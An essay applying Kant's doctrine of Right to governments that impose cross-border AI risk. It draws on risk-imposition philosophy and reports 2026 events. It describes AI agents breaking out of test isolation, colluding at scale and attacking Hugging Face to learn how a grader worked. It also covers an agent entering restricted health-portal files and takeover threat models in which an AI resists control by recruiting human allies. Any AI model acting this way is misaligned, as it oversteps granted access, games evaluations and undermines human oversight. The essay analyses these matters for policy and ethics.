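# Kant's doctrine of right and states that impose AI risk across borders

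## Kant's theory of right and the question it raises about AI

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that people may use force to uphold only one part of morality, which he called *Recht*, usually translated as Right. His theory of Right covers what citizens owe each other, what states owe each other, and what states owe to foreigners. It depends on the claim that no person or group can put others under an enforceable obligation just by deciding to, and that only a will that unites everyone concerned can do so.

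Suppose a government speeds up its work on advanced AI because it fears that a rival will get there first. Its advisers warn that the systems might slip out of control and that the damage would spread beyond its borders, but it decides the risk is worth taking. A farmer in a third country, which builds no such systems, now faces a cross-border AI risk, meaning a chance that an AI system will cause catastrophic harm to people outside the state that built or permitted it. She did not elect the government that took this decision, and no court with power over it will hear her. What gives it the authority to impose this risk on her?

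The situation in 2026 resembles this simplified example. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described a "barely controlled" AI race between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents that autumn. It also reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned the UN Security Council against letting talks on AI "drift toward global governance". At the same meeting Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Vashistha complained in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that other countries have little say in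 any of this.

Australia has already experienced a mild version of the farmer's position. An agent built by the American company OpenAI got into restricted files on an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it from the company only on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI said that the agent reached no patient records. This trespass by a company's system was far less serious than a catastrophe that a government had knowingly risked, but the Australians whose portal it was had no part in the decisions that led to it.

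### The two texts

Kant's answer to questions of this kind comes mainly from two late works. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), which Ian Johnston translated as *On Perpetual Peace* (2012), is a pamphlet in the form of a mock treaty, with preliminary and definitive articles. The *Doctrine of Right* (1797) is a treatise that forms the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. One English version, by William Hastie, is titled *The Science of Right*. The philosopher Paul Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, dates the treatise's publication to January 1797. Hastie, in his preface to Kant's *The Philosophy of Law* (1887), writes that it was on sale in the autumn of 1796 with 1797 on the title page, which is why some older books give 1796. A second edition followed in 1798 with replies to an early reviewer.

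Scholars cite *The Metaphysics of Morals* (volume 6) and *Toward Perpetual Peace* (volume 8) by volume and page of the German Academy edition. Readers can use citations such as 6:237 and 8:349 to find the same passages in any edition that carries this numbering, including the Cambridge translations.

The treatise is in poor shape. Kant was 73, and he sent the printer a disordered manuscript that may have included older drafts, as Capps and Rivers explain in *The Postulate of Public Right* (2024). He warned readers that he had worked out the later sections, on public right, less fully than the earlier ones (6:209), and those later sections matter most for relations between states. Still, he had long considered their subject, having taught natural law a dozen times since 1767.

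Kant also changed his mind about whether a federation of states should have power to coerce its members. According to *Kant's theory of peace*, he wanted a strong federation with that power in the 1780s. In the 1790s he defended a league without it, while still describing the stronger federation as what reason ideally requires. Anyone asking what Kant thought could authorise one state to endanger another's people therefore has to specify which period of his work, and which passage, they are relying on.

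### Right and ethics

*Recht* is hard to translate. Guyer argues that "law" is the wrong translation because Kant has a separate word for law (*Gesetz*) and accepts that some laws in force violate *Recht*. "Justice" is too broad, because *Recht*, or Right, contains only obligations that others may enforce. Kant gives the example of a servant who receives a year's wages in coin that has lost value since the contract was made. He grants that the servant's complaint is fair, but the contract did not cover the loss and no court could order the employer to pay more, so the complaint falls outside Right.

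Kant distinguishes Right from ethics by how a law moves people to obey (6:218–219). Every law makes some action a duty and connects that duty with an incentive. Ethical lawgiving makes the duty itself the incentive, so someone who keeps a promise only from fear of punishment falls short ethically. Juridical lawgiving, the kind that belongs to Right, admits any incentive. In Kant's example, a creditor's right to payment means that he can compel the debtor to pay, not that he can make the debtor feel the force of the obligation.

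Kant restricts the concept of Right in three ways (6:230). First, it covers only the outward relations of persons who can affect each other by what they do. Second, it concerns people's choices and not their mere wishes, so refusing someone charity is not a wrong in this sense. Third, it ignores what each party is after, so a sale is judged by whether both sides agreed freely, whatever profit either hoped to make. From there Kant reaches his Universal Principle of Right, that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. The innate right of freedom, the only right people have from birth, corresponds to this principle. It is independence from constraint by another's choice, so far as this fits the same freedom for all (6:237).

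Guyer gives two reasons for leaving motives out. Nobody can force another person to adopt a goal or to act from duty, because force can reach only behaviour. And nobody has the moral standing to police another's inner life. A government's motives for racing to build AI therefore neither excuse it nor, by themselves, condemn it. A government that races out of vanity and one that races from a sincere wish to protect mankind have the same standing under the principle of Right if they do the same thing to the farmer.

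Philosophers disagree about whether Right depends on the rest of Kant's ethics. Thomas Pogge, Marcus Willaschek and Allen Wood have argued that it does not. Guyer thinks this is plainly false as a reading of Kant, because the *Doctrine of Right* is half of a book on morals. Kant's predecessors had all treated Right as the enforceable part of morality, and Kant, who usually announced his innovations, gave no sign of breaking with them. Kant does call the law of Right a postulate incapable of further proof, which favors the independent reading, but the book's design seems to support Guyer. For the AI case, the dispute has less effect on the conclusions of the argument about authority than on who has reason to accept them. Someone who rejects Kant's ethics may still have to accept the argument if Right is independent, but if Guyer is correct, that person must first accept that people's freedom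 to set their own ends has the value Kant gives it.

### When force is rightful

Kant's theory of right starts from freedom, so he has to explain how coercion can be rightful. He defines a wrong as an action that hinders someone's freedom when that freedom is compatible with everyone else's. Coercion also hinders freedom, but coercion that stops a wrong removes an obstacle to freedom, and so is consistent with freedom under universal laws. Kant calls this "a hindering of a hindrance". If a man locks his neighbour in a cellar, a constable who breaks down the door and holds the man takes away only a liberty he never had a right to. Kant concludes that having a right and being entitled to compel others to respect it are the same thing.

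This does not justify force against someone who is not hindering anyone's freedom. Kant imagines a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man, who has attacked nobody, off a plank. Kant concedes that criminal law could not deter the act, because the threat of execution later weighs less than the certainty of drowning now, but he still denies that necessity can make a wrong lawful. A government that endangers bystanders to ensure its own survival will answer that its rival is the aggressor. But the farmer is not the rival, so the government's plea towards her looks much more like the shipwrecked man's than the constable's.

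The argument so far does not settle who decides whether a hindrance has occurred. In what Kant calls the state of nature, a condition without a common lawgiver, judge or enforcement, each party decides for itself. Even honest people will disagree, and then the stronger party imposes its own judgment on the weaker. Kant develops this point using property. A settler who declares a field his is claiming that everyone else must keep off it, but his word alone cannot oblige them, as the encyclopedia entry *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains. Kant holds that people are born equal, in the sense that nobody can bind others to more than they could bind him to in return (6:237–238).

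Kant calls a will like the settler's unilateral. A group's will is also unilateral when the group acts as one particular party among others. Only an omnilateral will, the united will of all who can affect one another, has the authority to bind everyone, and it requires common institutions. Until those institutions exist, the settler's claim is a provisional right. It holds in anticipation of common public law and becomes conclusive only under that law.

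### Three levels of public right

Public right is the body of laws that an authority must make public and enforce before people or states can stand in a lawful relation (6:311). In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:349), Kant states the premise of his peace plan: all who can influence one another must share some form of civil constitution. He lists three kinds. The first unites the individuals of one people in a state. The second, based on international right, governs relations between states. The third, based on cosmopolitan right, governs relations between states and foreign individuals as members of one world community. Kant added the category of cosmopolitan right only in the 1790s, and its best-known content is a stranger's claim to hospitality. He argues that peace needs all three kinds, because war remains possible if even one party can physically affect another while still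 in a state of nature.

The government racing to build AI answers to its own citizens under the right of a state, to its rival and the farmer's government under the right of nations, and to the farmer herself under cosmopolitan right.

Kant's theory comes under most strain at the second level. Individuals may force each other out of the state of nature and into a state. Kant says that this does not apply in quite the same way to states, because they already have their own lawful constitutions, and he settles for a free federation without coercive laws. Capps and Rivers think that this federation is his real view and that advocates of federal world government are wrong to invoke him. Yet in the same pages Kant says that, according to reason, states can leave lawlessness only by accepting public coercive laws, and he calls the federation a "negative surrogate" for a world republic.

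Under Kant's idea of injury by condition, a neighbour who stays in this lawless relation with me wrongs me by the standing threat alone, before any hostile act. Kant also describes the formidable power (*potentia tremenda*), a state that has grown so strong that others fear it, though it has attacked no one. To judge what states may do in such conditions, he offers a publicity test, by which a maxim affecting others' rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose.

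### The argument about AI

The case against the racing government has seven steps. (1) By speeding up advanced AI, a government raises the chance of catastrophe for people outside its borders (section 2). (2) Exposing them to that chance can wrong them under Right even if the catastrophe never comes (section 3). (3) The government's mandate from its own citizens is a unilateral will in relation to everyone else, so it cannot authorise the exposure (section 4). (4) The lack of common law between states does not permit the exposure either, because a state that remains in that condition already injures its neighbours (section 5). (5) A rival's programme, however frightening, does not give the government the authority it lacks (section 6). (6) The people exposed have their own claim under cosmopolitan right, in addition to any claim their governments can make for them (section 7). (7) Imposing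 the risk is therefore unauthorised until an arrangement that unites everyone who bears it permits it, and governments have a duty to work towards such an arrangement (section 8).

Step 4 is the closest to Kant's own words. Step 3 extends his claims about property to risk, and step 5 extends his claims about necessity and formidable powers. Step 1 is a factual claim about technology and politics. Scholars have written little that directly applies Kant's legal philosophy to AI risk, so steps 2, 6 and 7, as applied to AI, are reconstructions from his principles, and a good Kantian could reject any of them.

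Many readers will know Kant better for the idea that one must never treat people merely as means. That charge fits badly here, because the farmer's exposure does nothing for the government's plan, which would go just as well without her. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant does list among the duties of Right a duty not to make oneself a mere means for others. But the seven steps depend on who was entitled to decide, not on showing that anyone has used her.

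The same point separates the argument from a legal one with a similar conclusion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty of states to regulate AI on the precautionary principle and the human right to life, so its argument depends mostly on the danger. The Kantian argument holds even if the government is careful, means well and has judged the odds correctly. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wants its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI, and perhaps they will. But on Kant's view a benefit does not make up for missing authority, just as a man may not rebuild his neighbour's house without asking, even if the new one will be better. The government lacks authority because no law binds both it and the farmer, not because the farmer refuses, since Kant allows people to force an unwilling neighbour into a common legal order (6:256).

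## How one state's AI programme puts people abroad at risk

The Kantian argument starts from the factual claim that a government racing to build AI raises the chance of catastrophe for people in other countries. Part of this is easy to check, because governments publish their reasons for wanting AI and their plans for getting it. It is much harder to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much any one government adds to the danger, and well-informed people give very different answers.

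### What governments do and what they permit

President Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the plan's website, his administration says the federal government will bring AI into the armed forces, build high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and enforce export controls on AI computing hardware more strictly. The plan also responds to the dangers of AI by promising to invest in biosecurity and in research on controlling AI systems.

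The military went further in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued its own AI strategy. The Secretary of War used it to tell commanders that "speed wins" and to launch seven flagship projects. One project is to develop AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered the creation of a board that could waive rules that slow this work, unless a statute requires them.

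The Secretary wrote in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The memorandum concerns military uses of AI, and the Secretary may have been thinking more of unreliable software than of a global catastrophe. Still, he officially accepted a known hazard for a lead over rivals, and the Kantian argument is about decisions of that kind.

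Private companies build most of the leading American systems, and the government mostly leaves them alone. Ferguson describes the legislative framework of March 2026, in which the White House asked Congress to stop individual states from passing laws that get in the way of "global AI dominance", and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May Trump postponed an order on voluntary government review of new models, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. The weaker version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The White House Accord of September 2026 added more voluntary commitments (section 8).

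A government is more directly responsible for what it does, such as deploying an unreliable weapon, than for what it permits. When a company lawfully trains a dangerous model, the government is responsible for choosing not to stop it. This difference matters less to the farmer in a third country, because her own government can regulate an American company only within its own borders. Only the American government, which permits the training, can stop it.

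The line is also blurred in practice. The Department of War buys models from these companies and wants its contracts to permit "any lawful use" of them. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周 2026) that the US Treasury Secretary has pressed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 per cent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government.

The evidence about China is less direct. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan (青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). Qing Yuan calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the balance of power between countries. He or she mostly urges cooperation, and criticises governments that put their own security above everyone else's. A Kantian might agree with that criticism, though Qing Yuan seems to be aiming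 it at countries that restrict exports to China.

Writing from Singapore in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) takes a less generous view. He thinks China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, like the American plan, mentions safety while serving the national interest, and adds that both countries are producing more autonomous weapons, such as drone swarms. Neither source is as blunt as the Pentagon's memorandum, but both support the view that China, too, treats AI as a source of national power.

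### How harm could cross a border

The most extreme route is loss of control. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on it in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions as humans do today, and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. A system that could defeat the government of the country where it was built would be unlikely to limit its actions to that country.

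Governments might not agree on what was happening. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or the government. Assigning blame would presumably be harder still for a foreign government, because it would also have to consider whether the trouble was a hostile operation by a rival.

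Theft could also spread the danger abroad. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that leading American companies cannot yet protect their models or training methods. If one slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal its work and overtake it. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix this security problem, which he expects to take months, perhaps a year, though he admits that few share his view.

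AI can harm people through misuse even when no one loses control of it. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 criminals used AI to automate attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and that the attacks were traced to several countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people can, may make worse attacks possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains many disagreements, but two contributors share this worry. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI could let small groups build biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, expects AI to make biological weapons much easier to develop.

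Governments affect this danger through their policies on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Zhou notes that three leading Chinese companies have published the full weights of flagship models, so that businesses and universities anywhere can run them on their own servers. The American Action Plan also encourages open weights. Open weights help countries that could not build such models themselves, but if a model turns out to be dangerous, neither its maker nor the government that allowed its release can take it back.

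War is a third way one state's AI can endanger people abroad. Qing Yuan warns that automated command systems leave commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Zhou cites foreign press reports that American forces have used generative AI to select targets in Iran. Capri fears that faulty or compromised AI could start a world war.

Fearon is more sceptical about nuclear war. He argues that AGI will not let one nuclear-armed state reliably disarm another, because the attacker could never test such a complex operation in real conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. His fellow contributor Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain this ability might still attack first (section 6).

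A race between states could make all of these outcomes more likely by shortening the time for safety work. Brundage argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners, and that companies are already doing so. The Pentagon's target of adopting each new model within 30 days shows how this could happen in government, because it leaves little time to find out how the model behaves in a military setting.

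The political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A quicker and more transparent race would shorten that period. If she is right, a government that speeds up may lower the risk to foreigners, and the Kantian argument fails at its first premise. But her case depends on transparency, which rivals have strong reasons to avoid. It also addresses only the mistakes that states make about each other, and building a system sooner would not make it safer if its makers could not control it.

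### How large the risk is

The clearest warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

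The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They established that agents could get past a leading company's limits and cooperate on a large scale while doing so. This evidence falls far short of showing that AI systems could take over a country. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

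The incident also added to the rivalry between the United States and China. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, attributed it to America's market-led approach and low concern for safety. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says governments should take American warnings seriously, but usefully cautions against using them to entrench American companies or escalate the contest with Beijing.

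AI companies' own risk assessments are more reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that autonomous actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, that rating excludes the dangers of automated AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons, which the report treats separately.

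A low rating can mean that a company's safeguards work, or only that its models cannot yet do such harm. If weak capability is the main reason, the rating offers people abroad only limited reassurance, because companies and governments are working to make the models more capable.

Christiano's estimates are far higher. He told his Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Constantin reports that a week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of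 keeping it under control.

These numbers are an expert's judgement, since there is no record of past takeovers to count. Other experts are divided. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "not unreasonable". Zhong quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Anthropic and Christiano may disagree less than their figures suggest, because Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026, while Christiano was talking about models that companies may build over the next one to three years.

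The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that official circles in China know of the danger, though weak evidence of how likely it is. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid gains in AI ability, AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He also points out that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it.

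Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that China's official AI safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate its own progress, but that Beijing has also dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold the country back. Neither superpower could plausibly claim that nobody had raised the possibility of a catastrophe.

It is harder to say how much of the risk comes from one government's choices. If a rival would have built the same system a few months later, the first government may have added little. But Christiano expects more danger if developers race, so a government that encourages them to race probably adds to the risk. The Kantian argument requires only a real increase in risk that the government could foresee, and the evidence supports that better than any particular percentage.

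### Who would bear the risk

About 8.2 billion people are alive, including 340 million in the United States and 1.4 billion in China. Suppose an American AI system caused a catastrophe that endangered everyone equally. About 96 per cent of the people exposed would be foreigners, and about 79 per cent would live in neither the United States nor China. If the catastrophe started in China instead, about 83 per cent of those exposed would be foreigners.

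Suppose the American programme adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would kill one person in ten. The expected number of deaths in each group is then its population divided by 10,000. Both figures are invented, so the result is not a forecast.

| Where people live | Population | Share of those exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 4% | 34,000 |
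| China | 1.4 billion | 17% | 140,000 |
| Everywhere else | 6.46 billion | 79% | 646,000 |
| World | 8.2 billion | 100% | 820,000 |

An American government that considered only its own citizens would count about one in 24 of the expected deaths. It could honestly conclude that the programme was worth the risk to Americans, while someone who used the same odds but counted every death could conclude that it was reckless. Different odds would change the last column but not the shares.

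The shares would change if the harm were uneven. A war between the United States and China might kill a larger proportion of people in those two countries than elsewhere, while an engineered disease might do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. Control over AI is also uneven. According to Capri, the United States and China together accounted for more than 70 per cent of global AI investment in 2025 and 80 per cent of breakthrough research.

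In Kant's theory, exposing the farmer to this risk would be wrong even if she were the only person outside the United States, because she would have the same innate right of freedom. The number of foreigners matters to the question of consent. Even if Americans voted unanimously to accept the risk, only about one in 24 of the people exposed to it would have consented.

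## Whether creating a risk wrongs people who are never harmed

The second step of the Kantian argument is that the racing government may wrong the farmer in the third country by putting her at risk, even if she is never harmed. Suppose the government adds a one-in-fifty chance of a global catastrophe, but the catastrophe doesn't happen. The farmer brings in her harvest as usual and never learns of the risk. Nobody has touched her body or her property.

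Kant's wording does not settle whether creating a risk wrongs people who are never harmed. The universal principle of right (6:230) permits an action that can "coexist" with the freedom of all under one law that applies to everybody. It also permits an action if its maxim, the policy on which the person acts, lets each person's freedom of choice coexist with everyone's in that way. The innate right (6:237) is to freedom, which Kant defines as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", insofar as it can coexist with every other person's freedom in accordance with a universal law. The farmer seems to have kept her independence, since nobody constrained her to do anything. Kant left no theory of risk, so any answer has to come from his interpreters, philosophers who borrow from him, or reconstruction.

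The government could defend itself with an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who concluded that a risk is not a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) illustrates the argument with a workplace toxin that makes a quarter of the men who breathe it seriously ill. Each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin act or lacks them, so the figure of 25 per cent describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not the condition of any one worker. By the same reasoning, the AI systems either were going to break loose or were not, and the figure of "one in fifty" reflects only the advisers' ignorance about which.

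Perry allowed for limits on imposing risks. He argued that our interest in avoiding harm gives us a further interest in avoiding exposure to it, and that rights can protect both interests. He later softened his claim that risks are never harms. Still, if he was right about the toxin, it is hard to say what complaint a worker has if the toxin could never have affected them.

### Using or damaging what belongs to someone else

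In *Force and Freedom* (2009), which has greatly influenced recent work on Kant's political philosophy, Arthur Ripstein reads the innate right as a right to independence. A person is independent when she herself decides which purposes to pursue with her own means, which are her body and whatever she owns. As Wright explains in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* (2022), Ripstein thinks others can violate this independence only by damaging her means or using them without her permission.

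A wrong in this sense need not leave anyone worse off. A dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride may benefit her teeth, but still wrongs her, because the decision was hers. Conversely, someone can be left worse off without being wronged, as when another shopper buys the last quart of milk. Zanitelli (2022), in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, quotes Ripstein's example of a man who grows mushrooms in the shade of his neighbour's garage. The neighbour may pull the garage down, even if the sun then kills the mushrooms, because he does not owe anyone shade, but he may not carelessly spill fungicide on them.

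The dentist's case is an example of a wrong without harm, which is what the farmer's complaint has to be. But the dentist put his hands in someone's mouth, and the government has done nothing like that to the farmer. It has not used her either, since her exposure to the risk contributes nothing to its plans.

Ripstein makes room for risk through the standard of care, the level of caution that the law demands of people whose activities might injure others. As Zanitelli explains, Ripstein thinks Kant's principles limit the reasons lawmakers may use in setting this standard, but he does not claim that they yield one correct standard. In the case of driving, lawmakers have to ask what limits on a driver would reconcile his freedom with that of the people he might hit. They may not make him liable just because victims need money, or because liability would make society richer. Ripstein's account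 can therefore permit driving despite its risks, since a driver who takes the care that the law demands of everyone has done no wrong, even if he has an accident.

A reckless driver who gets home without hitting anyone cannot be sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because he has injured nobody. A court in a tort case has to decide whether this plaintiff may recover from this defendant, and Ripstein (2004), in *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort*, stresses that the plaintiff must show the right kind of relationship between herself and her injurer. If this were the only consideration, a government whose risky conduct happened to harm nobody would owe the farmer nothing.

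A Kantian can go further, though the step is a reconstruction. The universal principle applies to actions and maxims, which people must judge before they know the outcome. A man who races through a village at 150 kilometres an hour takes a liberty that he could not share with the villagers, whether or not a child steps into the road. If he injures someone, the victim gains a claim to damages, but he had already exceeded his rights by driving that way. The farmer's complaint would then be that the government took a liberty incompatible with hers.

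Wright gives another reason to think that Ripstein's two categories are too narrow. Ripstein says that a gunman who orders me to dance or be shot has chosen my purpose for me. But Kant says that nobody can make another person adopt an end. I dance to stay alive, and that end is my own. Wright concludes that the gunman wrongs me by restricting my options. If restricting people's options can wrong them in Kant's sense, a risk might wrong them this way without touching anything they own.

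### Rights against risk itself

In *The moral significance of risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that risk matters morally because it affects our interest in autonomy, which is separate from our interest in avoiding physical harm. He compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps around her. She has fewer safe ways to go, even if she never steps in a trap and doesn't know the traps are there. He adds that whoever imposes the risk has claimed an authority over her life that belongs to her.

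According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Oberdiek says in his 2017 book that people need enough safe options to plan a life, and that we should judge risks on the evidence a reasonable person would use. He can therefore allow driving if careful drivers leave everyone else enough safe options, but he then has to say how many are enough.

Steigleder objects that lost options are the wrong thing to measure. The toxin takes no option away from a worker who is immune to it. Oberdiek could reply that, on the evidence, every worker has to treat the factory as dangerous, but then the complaint rests on the danger of illness rather than on lost options. Steigleder also points out that holes dug along a pavement restrict where people can walk. Nobody has a complaint if the workmen fence the holes off and leave a safe way round.

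A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, makes a similar point by comparing two threats to a person sitting in a chair. In one, a device will kill her if she moves at all. In the other, someone aims a gun at her and intends to fire. The device closes off every option except sitting still, so it seems worse on Oberdiek's theory. But if she was going to sit still anyway, the gun is plainly the greater wrong.

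Steigleder starts from the right not to be harmed. He borrows the outline of his theory from Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, without claiming to interpret either exactly. In one example, Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger, but nothing happens because the magazine is empty. In hindsight Jones was never in danger, but Smith still should not have done it, even if Jones never noticed. Steigleder concludes that what people may do depends on what a reasonable person would have to assume at the time. This also answers the argument from Perry's toxin. The employer cannot rule out that any given worker is susceptible, so he owes each of them a reason for the exposure.

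Each person has a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. Steigleder thinks protecting the person at risk comes first, because the person creating the risk decides whether to act, while the person exposed to it can only wait for the result.

Steigleder permits driving, although philosophers often say that a theory of this kind would have to forbid it. A common reply to them is that drivers impose the same risk on one another, but he rejects it because some pedestrians and cyclists never drive. He argues instead that drivers can control the danger, since traffic rules make it possible to drive without hitting a pedestrian who also follows them, and that a ban would restrict drivers' freedom too much. A driver who stops paying attention loses the permission. Steigleder calls risks that people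 may generally take F-risks, for freedom. F-risks also include risks of minor or fully repayable harm, such as drinking coffee over a borrowed book that one can afford to replace.

All other risks are W-risks (for "well-being"), which Steigleder prohibits unless they have a special justification. He includes dangers that seem controllable but would harm a great many people if they occurred. A laboratory confident in its safeguards would therefore still need a special justification to risk a global catastrophe.

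Steigleder's defence of driving is not quite convincing. Tyres burst and drivers have heart attacks, so in a country with millions of drivers, some people will die even if every driver takes every precaution. He recognises this kind of problem with exhaust fumes, where one car makes no relevant difference to anyone's health but many cars do, and accidents seem to need the same treatment.

### Living at another's mercy

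*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) examines the relationship between the people who create a risk and those who bear it. It begins with two cases from the *New York Times*. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to join a "beta test". In March 2020 janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them, without warning, to clean rooms that people infected with the coronavirus had used, while Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technical and financial staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, asked who guaranteed her safety.

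The boy was unhurt and Ms Carrion did not catch the virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think both still suffered the injustice of domination. They take the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Someone who imposes a risk dominates others when he decides how safe they will be, is more or less free to do as he likes, and is unlikely to face consequences. In Arizona, companies had moved their tests from California to escape stricter rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

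The farmer is in a worse position than Ms Carrion, who could have left her job, though not easily. The farmer cannot escape the risk by moving anywhere on Earth, and she has no vote and no court to turn to. Her complaint stands even though the gamble did no harm, because her safety depended on someone else's decision either way.

Since every driver puts strangers slightly at his mercy, Maheshwari and Nyholm have to explain why driving is allowed. They suggest that even ordinary driving may involve some domination, but that its benefits often outweigh this. A government racing to build AI could say the same about the diseases that its AI might cure. They deny that the possible future benefits of safer cars oblige the boy's family to put up with the tests, but they give no clear rule for distinguishing the tests from ordinary driving. A better answer starts from their own claim that a risk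 is acceptable only if it belongs to a social practice that does not involve domination. Drivers have real power over pedestrians, but other people check that power, since pedestrians can vote to change the speed limits that drivers obey and the police can take away drivers' licences.

One difficulty for this theory is that the kind master dominates his slave without doing anything to him, so a government that could build dangerous AI but chooses not to would seem to dominate the farmer too. The wrong would then lie in the government's unchecked power, and creating the risk would only make that wrong worse. That brings the theory close to Kant's idea of injury by condition (section 5). Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that an imposed risk can deepen domination or extend it to a new part of someone's life, as when an employer who already controls a cleaner's hours also takes control of her health.

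The other difficulty is that Pettit's theory is about how to treat adults, so it does not cover people who cannot yet run their own lives. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that something else, perhaps a duty of care, must explain why it is wrong to endanger babies. Kant gives the innate right to every human being, so a Kantian does not need a separate theory for the farmer's infant son.

### Risks that everyone could take together

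The universal principle of right suggests a test for separating the careful driver from the reckless one. People may take a risk if everyone could have the same liberty at the same time and still be free. This test is a reconstruction, since Kant does not apply his principle to risk in this way.

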